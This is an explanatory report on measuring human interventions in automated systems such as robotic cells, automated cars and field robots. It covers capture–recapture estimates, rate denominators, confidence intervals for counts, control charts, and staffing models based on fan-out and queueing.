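Researchers have since looked for better data. The proceedings of a symposium on aviation psychology, ISAP (2021), include a study of safety-producing behaviour that operators described in ASRS reports, and work on learning from observed flights. But *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) still lists empirical data on resilient behaviour in daily airline operations among the field's needs.

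### Where to look for missing events

The easiest place to start is data the machine already stores. Many controllers record the times of resets, guard-door openings and switches between automatic and manual mode. An analyst can search for a door opening followed shortly by a restart, or for unusually long work cycles, and then check whether the log has an entry for the same time. This should find many of the 20-second stops that fall below a logging threshold. It will also flag cleaning visits, which are not interventions, and it will miss an operator who slows the conveyor from a separate panel or an inspector who refits parts downstream.

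With more effort, telemetry can also reveal problems that were prevented. Holbrook and colleagues used flight-recorder data from 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that were not. They trained a program to estimate, moment by moment, how likely a flight was to end up too fast. Then they searched the uneventful flights for moments when the probability rose and fell again. In one, it dropped sharply after the selected speed decreased. An engineer could apply the same method to the position of parts on a conveyor. The method shows when a risk went away, but not why the person acted or whether the risk would have gone away without help.

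Unusual behaviour in telemetry does not prove that a rescue took place. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 12.4% of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports kept fully to the height and route limits of the published arrival procedures. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, but the flight tracks alone don't show how many.

When people help from a distance, the remote-access software can list their sessions, with the machine, duration and commands for each. The list won't include advice given by phone or chat to someone on site. The commands are a better guide to the number of interventions than the session count, because a technician may open a session only to watch, or may leave one open all day and fix six things in it.

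Video is useful for finding interventions that leave no electronic trace, and a reviewer can watch a sample instead of the whole recording. For example, a reviewer could draw twenty 15-minute windows at random from 80 hours of operation, nights included, and count the interventions in those five hours. Ten interventions would suggest about 160 in the full period. But an event that happens only once in the 80 hours has about a 6% chance of falling inside the sample, so a short sample can estimate how often small, frequent fixes occur but will probably miss rare, serious ones. Cameras also have blind spots, and a recording may show a hand moving a part without showing why.

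An observer who stays for whole shifts can hear a radio call, notice that someone has straightened a part, and ask the operator about it. This is expensive, and one person can't watch two machines that need help at the same time. People may also behave differently when observed. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, which reduces that problem but raises one about consent.

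The observer's form also affects what gets recorded. LOSA forms centre on threats and errors, but Holbrook and colleagues point out that operators often act before a threat appears. Air traffic services in Britain and Ireland have a survey that looks for this proactive behaviour, but only in five areas, including visual scanning and active listening. A factory's form should have a box for help given before anything went wrong.

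End-of-shift interviews are the best way to learn what people intended. Holbrook's interviewers asked each pilot for one specific unplanned event, which tends to get more detail than asking how the day went. But interviews are a poor way to count events. Tucker and Spear's *Operational Failures and Interruptions* describes nurses who have to solve problems in real time and often switch problems as new information arrives. Someone who has worked like that for eight hours will not remember every small fix, and cannot mention a mistake she never noticed. The analyst can still use interviews to learn which kinds of event to search for in the telemetry and video.

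### Estimating the events that nobody caught

Combining two incomplete sources gives a longer list of interventions, and the overlap between them indicates how many both missed. For example, over the same shifts, a machine log might record 60 interventions and an observer 50, with 30 appearing in both.

| | Observer noted it | Observer did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the machine log | 30 | 30 | 60 |
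| Not in the machine log | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| **Total** | **50** | **50 (estimated)** | **100 (estimated)** |

The observer's 50 events serve as a test of the log. It contains 30 of them, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all interventions, its 60 entries are 60% of the total, and the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The general formula is

estimated total = (events in source A × events in source B) / events in both,

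which here is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two sources together hold 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different events, so an estimated 20 escaped both. The log's completeness is 60% and the observer's is 50%.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next, which is why the method is called *capture–recapture*. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied it to kidney injuries caused by drugs in France, where the researchers' own patient cohort captured 75% of the cases and a database of spontaneous reports captured 6.1%. A source that weak adds few new cases, but its overlap with the stronger source still helps estimate how many cases the stronger one missed.

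Chance alone makes the figure of 100 uncertain. With an overlap of 30, the usual 95% interval runs from about 84 to 115. Matching errors add to this uncertainty. If the observer's watch is a few minutes off and the analyst fails to recognise five of the 30 shared events, the estimate rises from 100 to 60 × 50 / 25 = 120. Both sources must also define an intervention the same way, or some events will have no possible match.

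The calculation assumes *independence*, which means the observer is equally likely to note an event whether or not it is in the log. This is often false. A halt that turns on the cell's warning lamp is likely to appear in both records, while an operator nudging a part without stopping the cell is likely to appear in neither.

Here is what that could do to the same figures. Suppose there were really 130 interventions, 40 of them halts and 90 quiet corrections.

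| | Actual number | In the log | Noted by the observer | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | 40 | 30 | 32 | 24 |
| Quiet corrections | 90 | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| **Total** | **130** | **60** | **50** | **30** |

The totals are still 60, 50 and 30, so the formula gives 100, but the true number is 130 and 50 events appear in neither source. Conspicuous events enlarge the overlap, which makes the log look more complete than it is. Estimating each kind separately corrects this, giving 30 × 32 / 24 = 40 halts and 30 × 18 / 6 = 90 quiet corrections. The separate estimates are less precise, however. With an overlap of only six, one more match would change the 90 to 77, and one fewer would change it to 108.

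Dependence between the sources can also make the estimate too high. An observer who knows that the log covers halts may write down only the quiet corrections, which shrinks the overlap. She should therefore note everything and not see the log until she has finished. The calculation can't account for events that neither source could have caught, such as rework in another building. Underestimation is probably the more common error, because most sources are more likely to include events that are long, loud or disruptive, so it is sensible to treat 100 as a minimum unless there is evidence to the contrary.

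### Counting the help without policing the helpers

A log of every reset, remote session and door opening also records what workers do all day, and cameras and observers add detail. Workers can reasonably object that an employer who collects this data to judge a machine may later use it to set their pace or discipline them. The operator who rescues the machine most often will have the most entries, and a supervisor could mistake them for her errors. Staff who expect this will find ways to help that leave no trace, so the surveillance would also make the data less complete.

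The best answer comes from reporting schemes that separate learning from punishment. ASRS was receiving an average of 1,964 new reports a week when Holbrook and colleagues wrote about it, so people in aviation do report when they have a suitable channel. Airlines also run voluntary programmes, in which a committee reviews each report, may interview the pilot and plans how to prevent a recurrence. The LOSA organisers gave the PARC/CAST group more than 2,200 narratives from observers, with the identities removed. *Using Positive Deviance* credits the increase in reports at Hospital Albert Einstein to a system that is anonymous, non-punitive and easy to use.

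They also acknowledge that errors remain underreported and that nobody can validate an anonymous report. Anonymity also makes the two-source estimate harder. Holbrook and colleagues found that much of the data in the US regulator's safety-sharing system lacks the airline and the time of flight. Removing these details protects people, but it prevents analysts from reliably matching a report with other records of the same flight, and the estimate depends on counting those matches.

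A factory can reduce this conflict by having someone outside the chain of command do the matching. That person needs exact times and machine numbers but not names, and can delete the video once the matching is done. Managers then receive totals by type of event and by role. Because the estimate works on a sample, the factory can remove the cameras and the observer after a few weeks and bring them back when the machine or the staffing changes. On a shift with a single operator, a time stamp is enough to identify that person. The operator's protection then depends on a written agreement that nobody will use the data for discipline, and on managers keeping that agreement.

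They also have to act on what they learn. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." Tucker and Edmondson also found that managers heard about more problems when they were present on the ward.

Workers may have their own reasons to want their interventions counted. Tucker and Edmondson watched some nurses for an entire shift, and nine out of ten of them stayed late to finish caring for their patients, working an average of 45 extra minutes without pay. A record of the problems they had fixed that day would have supported a request for more staff, provided the nurses could see it too.

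## Turning counts into rates that can be compared across tasks, shifts and sites

The *intervention rate* makes it possible to compare sites that have run for different lengths of time:

intervention rate = interventions / exposure.

The same formula gives a rescue rate if the analyst counts only rescues. A rate is an average count per unit of exposure, so it can exceed 1, as *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* points out. A delivery robot that needs three rescues on one mission and none on the next has a rate of 1.5 per mission, although only half of its missions needed any help. People often confuse the rate with the share of missions that needed help, so a report should state which one it gives.

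### Choosing the exposure

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed disengagements that four companies reported from tests of automated cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The data are old, but they show how much exposure matters.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
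| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles while Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000. The count should be divided only by the amount of operation in which someone could have intervened and the intervention would have been recorded. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2021) used only the miles each car drove in autonomous mode during the months it was active. Including miles driven manually would have lowered the rate even if the automation performed no better.

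Two reasonable measures of exposure, such as operating time and distance, can still rank the same machines differently. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes 16 missions in which a four-legged robot surveyed trees in Finland, Britain and Switzerland while a safety operator followed with a remote control. The robot ran for an average of 114 seconds between interventions on the fourth Finnish mission and 100 seconds on the fifth, so the fourth looks better by time. But the fifth looks better by distance, because the robot moved faster and covered 51 metres between interventions, compared with 39 on the fourth.

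Speed has the same effect on robot arms. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) tested its own control software in one-hour simulated runs, with and without training that speeds up the arm's movements. The simulator reset the task whenever the robot exceeded a time limit, and the company counted each reset as an intervention. The last two rows below are calculated from the company's published averages.

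| | Without faster movements | With faster movements |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks per hour | 250.5 | 572.6 |
| Mean time between interventions | 72.4 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Interventions per hour | 50 | 92 |
| Interventions per 1,000 completed tasks | 198 | 160 |

The faster version needs more help per hour but less per task. The bottom row is approximate because the company averaged each figure over three tasks, but the success rates also slightly favour the faster version (78.5%, compared with 76.8% without faster movements). A manager deciding how many helpers to put on a shift needs the hourly figure, since helpers work by the hour, while one with a fixed number of orders to fill needs the figure per task.

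The time limit also distorts the hourly figure for machines that rarely finish a task. GR00T N1.5, one of the competing models in the test, completed about one task an hour with ordinary training data, yet its mean time between interventions was 20.4 seconds. The limits were 15 seconds for two of the tasks and 30 seconds for the third, an average of 20, so a robot that never finished a task would have scored about the same. On this measure GR00T scores half as well as the faster Habilis-β, which completed more than 400 times as many tasks.

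A supplier with several exposures to choose from can pick the one that looks best after seeing the results. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends fixing units and denominators in advance for recording how often a robot's safety filter overrides its commands. The same rule makes sense for counting human interventions.

### How far chance can move a rate

The robotic cell with 30 stops in 470 minutes of running time needs 3.8 rescues per running hour. Another shift with the same machine and the same parts might bring 24 stops or 37. If rescues occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the mean. A count of *x* then has a standard deviation of about √*x*, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the rate is

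(*x* ± 1.96√*x*) / exposure.

For 30 rescues this gives 19 to 41. The exact Poisson calculation, which most statistical software offers, gives 20 to 43, or 2.6 to 5.5 rescues per running hour. Halving the width of the interval takes four times the exposure, so four such shifts with 120 rescues in total would narrow it to between 3.2 and 4.6 rescues per running hour.

The approximation fails for small counts. With three rescues, it gives a lower limit below zero, while the exact interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. With no rescues, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were known to be zero.

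A better way to handle a count of zero is to work out how high the risk could be without making the clean record surprising. If each mission has a probability *p* of needing a rescue, the chance of no rescues in *n* independent missions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Zero rescues in 300 missions are therefore still consistent with a rate of 1 in 100, since a robot with that rate would complete 300 missions without help about one time in twenty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that covers other confidence levels, where the numerator is about 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

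Three of the forest robot's missions passed without an intervention, but each lasted less than eight minutes. The shortest took 432 seconds, or 0.12 hours, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its rate is 3/0.12, or 25 interventions per hour. The fourth Finnish mission, with seven interventions, had almost exactly that rate. The paper's results table lists the length of the clean mission as its mean time between interventions. This makes it look nearly four times as good as the fourth mission, a difference the data are too few to support.

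*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long when a study reports zero events. The rule of three accounts only for the sample size, so it needs adjusting when a log misses some rescues. If a log catches 60% of rescues, zero entries in 300 missions are consistent with a rate as high as 3/(0.6 × 300), or 1 in 60.

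### When rescues come in clusters

Poisson intervals assume that one rescue doesn't make another more likely. A pallet of warped cartons can jam a gripper all afternoon, and a faulty software release can stop every robot in the building. Here are the rescues from ten invented shifts, with a bad pallet in the last:

2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 19.

The total is 40 rescues, an average of 4 per shift. The Poisson formula gives an interval of 2.8 to 5.2, but it assumes that the variance equals the mean. Here the variance is 28.7, about seven times the mean. Statisticians call this *overdispersion* and write the ratio of variance to mean as φ (phi). A simple correction, the quasi-Poisson method, multiplies the standard error by √φ, here about 2.7, which widens the interval to between 0.7 and 7.3 rescues per shift.

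Pan and colleagues applied this correction to the Californian data. They found φ of about 2 for Waymo, 3 for Pony AI, and close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, which looked like weak evidence of improvement when they assumed Poisson errors. After the correction, they could not distinguish the trend from no change, and they concluded that monitoring should continue. Cruise's fall of 7% a month was still distinguishable from no change after the correction.

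The same calculation for the forest robot's 16 missions gives a φ of about 1.3, so clustering between missions was mild. The researchers had already reduced it by merging commands the safety operator gave within 10 seconds of each other. They also noticed that operators tended to intervene repeatedly in a few parts of a mission, which a single count per mission cannot show.

The *negative binomial* model treats overdispersion as part of the process. It assumes that each shift has its own underlying rate, drawn from a skewed distribution in which most shifts are quiet and a few are very busy. The variance is then

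μ + *k*μ²,

where μ is the average and *k* measures how much the underlying rates differ. If *k* is zero, the model reduces to Poisson. In the ten shifts, *k* is about 1.5. Under a Poisson model with an average of 4, a shift with 19 or more rescues would come about once in 20 million shifts. Under the fitted negative binomial it would come about once in 40, which is easier to believe of a factory.

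An analyst who doesn't want to choose a distribution can *resample by shift*. A computer draws ten shifts at random from the ten on record, allowing repeats, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval, which for these data is about 1.9 to 7.5. The computer has to draw whole shifts, because drawing single hours or rescues would treat the rescues caused by the bad pallet as independent and make the interval too narrow again. If one software release affected a whole week, the analyst should resample weeks.

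None of these methods can make up for having seen only one bad pallet, which is missing from about a third of the resamples. The long-run rate is very uncertain, because one bad pallet in ten shifts is compatible with one every other shift or one every 400 shifts. Reporting the ordinary rescues and the clusters separately, with the cause of each cluster, is more informative than giving a single average of 4. The manager can then ask the carton supplier how often its cartons warp.

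### Comparing sites that do different work

Suppose site A gives its robot 900 easy jobs and 100 hard ones, while site B gives the same model 500 of each.

| | Easy jobs | Rescues | Hard jobs | Rescues | Rescues per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 19 |
| Site B | 500 | 4 (0.8%) | 500 | 40 (8%) | 44 |

Site B has a lower rescue rate than site A on both easy and hard jobs, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because half of its jobs are hard, compared with a tenth at site A. Comparing only the overall rates in the last column would therefore lead a manager to copy the wrong site.

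*Standardisation* removes this effect by applying each site's own rates to the same mix of jobs. With half easy and half hard jobs, site A's rescue rate would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, or 55 rescues per 1,000 jobs.

| Common mix | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 19 | 15 |
| 70% easy, 30% hard | 37 | 30 |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 55 | 44 |

Site B's rate is 20% lower than site A's on every mix. But both rates depend heavily on the mix, so the best mix to use is the one the manager expects at the next site. If that site will handle a kind of job that neither A nor B has tried, weighting can't supply a rate for that job.

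The adjusted figures are also less certain than they look. Site A's rate on hard jobs is based on ten rescues, and its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%. Site B's runs from about 6% to 11%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the sites, so the manager has reason to stop believing that A is better, but little reason to announce that B is better.

Staff should also classify jobs as easy or hard by what they know before the job starts, such as the weight of the carton or the width of the aisle. If they label a job "hard" because the robot needed help with it, every site will have a low intervention rate on easy jobs, however well its robots work.

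Sometimes several conditions change at once, and standardisation cannot separate their effects. In June 2024 the forest robot needed 23 interventions in 37 minutes at Wytham Woods near Oxford. Two weeks later, in a Swiss forest, it needed eight in 36 minutes. The Swiss plot had less undergrowth, but the team had also gone back to a walking controller that used the robot's sensors, having used a blind one at Wytham. The team did not run the blind controller on the Swiss plot, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The researchers wrote that it was difficult to claim specific achievements in autonomy from a system that kept changing in different conditions.

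### Why a quiet night shift may be a bad sign

A shift may have few interventions because the machine was reliable or because nobody was there to intervene. In this example, a robotic cell makes one part per minute of running time. By day, an operator stands beside it, clears 30 stops and makes 20 small corrections that prevent further stops. At night, one technician looks after the whole building and takes an average of 28 minutes to reach the cell. Nobody is there to prevent stops, so the cell runs for only 12 minutes at a time.

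| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 50 | 11 |
| Interventions per scheduled hour | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Interventions per running hour | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Stops | 30 | 12 |
| Stops per running hour | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Average wait for help | None | 28 minutes |
| Parts made | 470 | 144 |

Per scheduled hour, the night shift seems to need less than a quarter of the help. Dividing by running hours instead removes most of the difference, but the night shift still appears to need less. Only the stops, waiting time and lost output show that the cell is doing worse at night. The night figures also include a stop that nobody answered. The cell had been waiting for 24 minutes when the shift ended, and a log of interventions would omit the stop.

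*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), a simulation study in which human workers support the robots, sensibly counts a delivery as late if it misses its deadline or is still incomplete after an extra day. Requests that nobody completes therefore count against the system. The study also warns that utilisation, the share of a shift in which workers are occupied, does not show whether a worker is available where a robot needs one. For example, a technician who is busy for only 40% of the night may be on the wrong floor for the rest of it.

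Night shifts often differ from day shifts in their work as well as their staffing. If supervisors save the awkward parts for the day, the night rate will be low partly because the work is easier, so the comparison should be between shifts doing the same kind of job. Moving the day operator to nights for a week would help show how much of the remaining difference comes from having someone beside the cell.

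### From five known sites to a sixth

A company has run the same robots at five sites and recorded 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 rescues per 100 hours, an average of 4. Before it opens a sixth site, it may want to know how accurately it has measured that average and how high the rate at the new site could be. The new site's rate is much less certain than the average and could be well above it.

With an average *m*, a standard deviation *s* and *k* sites, a simple normal calculation puts the upper ends of the 95% intervals at

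- average over such sites: *m* + *t* × *s* / √*k*
- a new site: *m* + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

*s* is 2.35, and *t*, which allows for having only five sites, is 2.78. The upper limit for the average is about 6.9 rescues per 100 hours, and the upper limit for the sixth site is about 11.1. More sites would mainly improve the estimate of the average. With 50 sites and the same spread, the limit for the average would fall to 4.7, but the limit for a new site would still be 8.8 because sites differ. A company that staffs its sixth site for the average, or even for the upper limit of the average, may have too few people there.

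Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine trials from different hospitals. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, discussed predicting the effect in a new study from the spread among earlier ones. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula, which takes *t* from a distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom instead of *k* − 1, and calls this change ad hoc. If the whole spread between the five sites were real, the change would raise the limit from 11.1 to 12.2, which shows how much the answer depends on technical choices when there are only five sites.

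The simple calculation has worse faults. Its lower limit for the sixth site is −3.1 rescues per 100 hours, which is impossible. It also ignores exposure, so its upper limit is 11.1 however long the sites ran. If each site ran for only 100 hours, the five rates come from counts of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and chance alone would produce a variance of about 4 out of the observed 5.5, so the sites might hardly differ. If each ran for 10,000 hours, chance would produce a variance of only 0.04, and the differences would be almost entirely real.

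A *multilevel count model* separates the two sources of variation. It assumes that each site has its own true rate, drawn from a distribution that cannot go below zero, and that the number of rescues at a site varies by chance around that rate multiplied by the site's exposure. A simple version, with a gamma distribution for the true rates, puts the upper limit for the sixth site at about 6.7 if each site ran for 100 hours and about 9.7 if each ran for 10,000. Both figures are too low because this version treats the average and spread of the true rates as known. A full model would give higher limits. The model also revises the estimates for the existing sites. With 100 hours of data, it would estimate the true rate at the worst site as about 5 instead of 8, because some of those eight rescues were probably bad luck. With 10,000 hours, it would leave the 8 almost unchanged. It can also include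 each site's task mix and staffing.

Even with a good model, five sites reveal little about the spread. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) tested prediction intervals on many simulated collections of studies. The usual formula fell short of 95% coverage when there were few studies. A method based on repeated simulation averaged 95% coverage with as few as three studies, but most of its intervals covered nearly all possible new results and some covered far fewer than 95%. A company has only one interval, so it cannot tell which kind it has.

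Higgins and colleagues also required the new study to be "sufficiently similar" to the old ones. Companies often start with the sites that have the best floors and the most enthusiastic staff, so the sixth site may not resemble the first five. If the first five all had an operator beside the machine and the sixth will have none, the prediction does not apply to it.

### Watching for change over time

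A site that keeps counting can plot its rate on a *control chart* to see when something has changed. The version for counts is the *u chart*. Its centre line is the average rate *u* from a stable period, and its limits for a period with exposure *n* are

*u* ± 3√(*u*/*n*).

Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) illustrates this with 20 computer-generated counts from a process with an average of 2. The upper limit is 2 + 3√2, or 6.24. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart has none. The highest count is 5, so the chart correctly raises no alarm.

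For the robotic cell, with an average of 30 stops per shift, the limits are about 14 and 46. For a half shift they widen to 7 and 53 (as a rate per full shift), because chance variation is proportionally larger over a shorter period. A shift with 50 stops would be a reason to check the gripper, the parts and any software update. A shift with 12 would also be worth checking, because the machine may have improved, the operator may have been away, or the log may have stopped working.

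The limits come from the Poisson distribution, so clustering makes them too narrow here too. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* states that the counts must be independent and proportional to the opportunity for them to occur. If φ is 4 in an ordinary month, the limits should be twice as far from the centre line, or people will be looking for causes nearly every week. Another solution is to plot clusters instead of single rescues.

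Control charts are slow to detect small changes. If the average rose from 30 stops a shift to 36, a chart of daily shifts would take more than 20 shifts, on average, to show a point above the limit, which is over four weeks at five shifts a week. Plotting weekly totals would shorten the delay to about three weeks. The centre line has to stay at the stable period's average, because an average recalculated every week would rise along with the problem. Staff should mark each software release and staffing change on the chart. Pan and colleagues recommend treating a software or policy change as a repair and comparing the failures before and after it.

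### Minutes of help as well as the number of rescues

A count gives a 20-second reset the same weight as a 20-minute repair. Suppose a new gripper cuts the stops in a shift from 30 to 15, but parts now wedge so tightly that each jam takes three minutes to clear. The rate falls from 3.8 to 2.1 stops per running hour, and a control chart would show a clear improvement. But the operator's handling time rises from 10 to 45 minutes per shift, or from 21 to 103 minutes per 1,000 parts.

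A report should give *handling minutes per unit* alongside the intervention rate. If a helper has to walk to the machine, the log should also include travel. The hospital simulation records human support minutes and reports travel to support locations separately. It also counts idle periods of at least ten minutes. Length matters because six free periods of five minutes add up to half an hour but give a worker hardly any chance to do another job.

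Counting only minutes can also mislead, because it hides how often someone has to step in. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines a robot's intervention rate as the share of time during which an intervention is active. By this measure, thirty 20-second resets and one ten-minute repair give the same result, although the resets need someone close by all day. The forest robot operated on its own for more than 90% of its mission time. Its interventions lasted about 20 seconds on average, but it needed one every two and a half minutes, and the safety operator walked behind it for all 16 missions.

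## What happens to the rescue work when the system is scaled up

The forest robot's safety operator could not help any other machine. A company that plans to run a hundred machines usually hopes to employ far fewer than a hundred helpers, so it needs to know how many machines one person can look after. The times in an event log give a first estimate, but it is nearly always too high, and the error is largest when many machines need help at once.

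### How many machines one person can keep running

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with *neglect time*, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user turns to something else. They combine it with *interaction effort*, roughly the time the user needs to get the robot working again. In the terms used for the robotic cell, one machine takes up this share of a person's attention:

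attention demand = rescue time / (time running alone + rescue time)

Fan-out is the inverse:

fan-out = (time running alone + rescue time) / rescue time

The cell runs alone for 15.7 minutes (940 seconds), and an operator beside it clears a stop in 20 seconds. The cell takes up 20/960 of her time, or about 2%, so the fan-out is 48 cells per operator. But 48 cells won't all fit within her reach, so she would have to walk to some of them. If each rescue takes two minutes including the walk, the fan-out drops to 17.7/2, or about 8.8.

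In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time, which can give a slightly different answer. Time spent steering a car counts as activity because the car keeps moving, but the cell stands still while someone frees a part, so that time is excluded and the formula gives 15.7/2, or 7.8. The results are compatible because a person looking after 8.8 cells would have 7.8 of them running at any moment and be busy with the other one.

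A supplier can raise the fan-out without improving the machine. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If the cell worked at half speed and jammed as often per part, it would run for 31 minutes between stops, and one person could look after almost 17 cells. Those cells would make no more parts than 8.8 cells at full speed, so a quoted fan-out is of little use without the output per helper.

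Even an accurately measured fan-out is an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines stop one after another at regular intervals, that the helper is always ready for the next one, and that a rescue takes the same time however many machines she has. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations are more varied. If these delays added 30 seconds to each rescue in the factory, the fan-out would drop from 8.8 to 7.3.

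The time a machine runs alone is also hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they made progress. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Video recordings showed users redirecting robots before they reached a dead end, and giving them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the person misjudges that ability. In the study that tested this model, the two most common older models both gave figures that were too high.

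The shortfall can be large. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one operator controlling several unmanned aircraft. Including the time that aircraft wait while the operator gets reoriented, deals with other aircraft or has lost track of the situation cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. In a highly automated system, where the operator handled only exceptions, the cut was still 36%. The same percentages would reduce 8.8 cells to between 2.9 and 5.6. The factory may do better than that, because a halted cell with a lit warning lamp is easier to notice than an aircraft drifting off course, but there is no reason to expect the full 8.8.

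### Waiting while the helper is busy elsewhere

Engineers have long studied how several machines share one attendant, a problem they call *machine interference*. Suppose one attendant serves *N* identical cells, helping one at a time. Each cell runs for an average time *R* before it stops, and each rescue takes the attendant an average time *S*, including the walk. Both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

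If *n* cells are stopped, the other *N* − *n* can still stop, each at a rate of 1/*R*, while the attendant gets cells going again at a rate of 1/*S*. In the long run, the number of stopped cells must go from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it goes back. This gives

*P*(*n* + 1) = (*N* − *n*) × (*S*/*R*) × *P*(*n*),

where *P*(*n*) is the share of time in which *n* cells are stopped. For the cell with two-minute rescues, *S*/*R* is 0.128. With three cells, the shares for zero, one, two and three stopped cells are in the proportion 1 : 0.383 : 0.098 : 0.012. These add up to 1.493, so no cell is stopped for 1/1.493 of the time, or 67%, and the attendant is busy for the remaining 33%. The average number of cells running is her busy share multiplied by *R*/*S*, because she has to clear stops as fast as they occur.

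The table gives results for larger groups. The wait is the time before the attendant sets out for the cell. The last column assumes that each cell makes one part per running minute, the attendant costs $30 an hour, and a cell costs $20 an hour whether or not it runs. All these figures are invented.

| Cells per attendant | Attendant busy | Average wait | Uptime | Cost per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
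| 1 | 11% | None | 89% | 94 cents |
| 3 | 33% | 30 seconds | 86% | 58 cents |
| 6 | 62% | 1.7 minutes | 81% | 52 cents |
| 9 | 84% | 3.9 minutes | 73% | 53 cents |
| 12 | 95% | 7.5 minutes | 62% | 60 cents |

When one attendant covers nine cells that stop at random, uptime is 73%, compared with 89% for a cell with its own attendant. She is still idle for a sixth of the time, but she cannot save up that time for the moments when three cells stop together. A calculation from the fan-out of 8.8 leaves out these overlaps, so it predicts that she would be almost fully occupied and that uptime would barely fall. The cheapest arrangement here has six or seven cells per attendant, which leaves her free for about a third of her shift. A manager who sees her waiting and gives her six more cells raises the cost of every part.

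Random stops would also make 48 cells too many for one person. Even if one person could reach them all, each stopped cell would wait about 100 seconds for a 20-second fix, and uptime would drop from 97.9% to about 89%.

In a large fleet, a few stopped machines hardly reduce the number that can still ask for help, so a simpler formula works. If requests arrive at random at a steady rate and one attendant is busy for a share *b* of the time, then

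average wait = *S* × *b* / (1 − *b*).

If each rescue takes two minutes, the average wait is one minute when the attendant is busy a third of the time, 8 minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. This formula overstates the wait when there are only a handful of cells. With three cells and an attendant who is busy a third of the time, the interference model gives 30 seconds instead of a minute. In both models, waiting increases much faster than workload, so a pilot at that workload gives little warning of the waits at 80%.

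### Staffing a remote support centre

Remote assistants don't have to walk to each rescue, and many of them can share one queue. If ten assistants share the requests and each is busy 80% of the time, the average wait for a two-minute rescue falls from 8 minutes to about 25 seconds, because all ten are unlikely to be occupied for long. A large fleet can therefore keep its assistants busier than a small one and still answer faster, provided the requests are independent.

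Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculated how many people such a centre would need for automated cars. The alternative at the time was a safety driver in each car, which requires one person per vehicle however rarely the car needs help. In the system they considered, a car that predicts trouble sends its situation to the centre, where software simulates several ways the scene might develop. A different person chooses a path for each version, and the car receives the answers before it reaches the difficult spot. Each request therefore creates a batch of tasks at once.

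When tasks arrive in batches, average workload is a poor guide to staffing. Suppose cars send 10 requests an hour, each request creates 20 tasks and each task takes 30 seconds. That is 100 minutes of work per hour, which two people could do if it arrived evenly. But answering one request without delay takes 20 people, who would be busy only 8% of the time. Daw and colleagues therefore choose the number of staff according to how often tasks may outnumber the people available.

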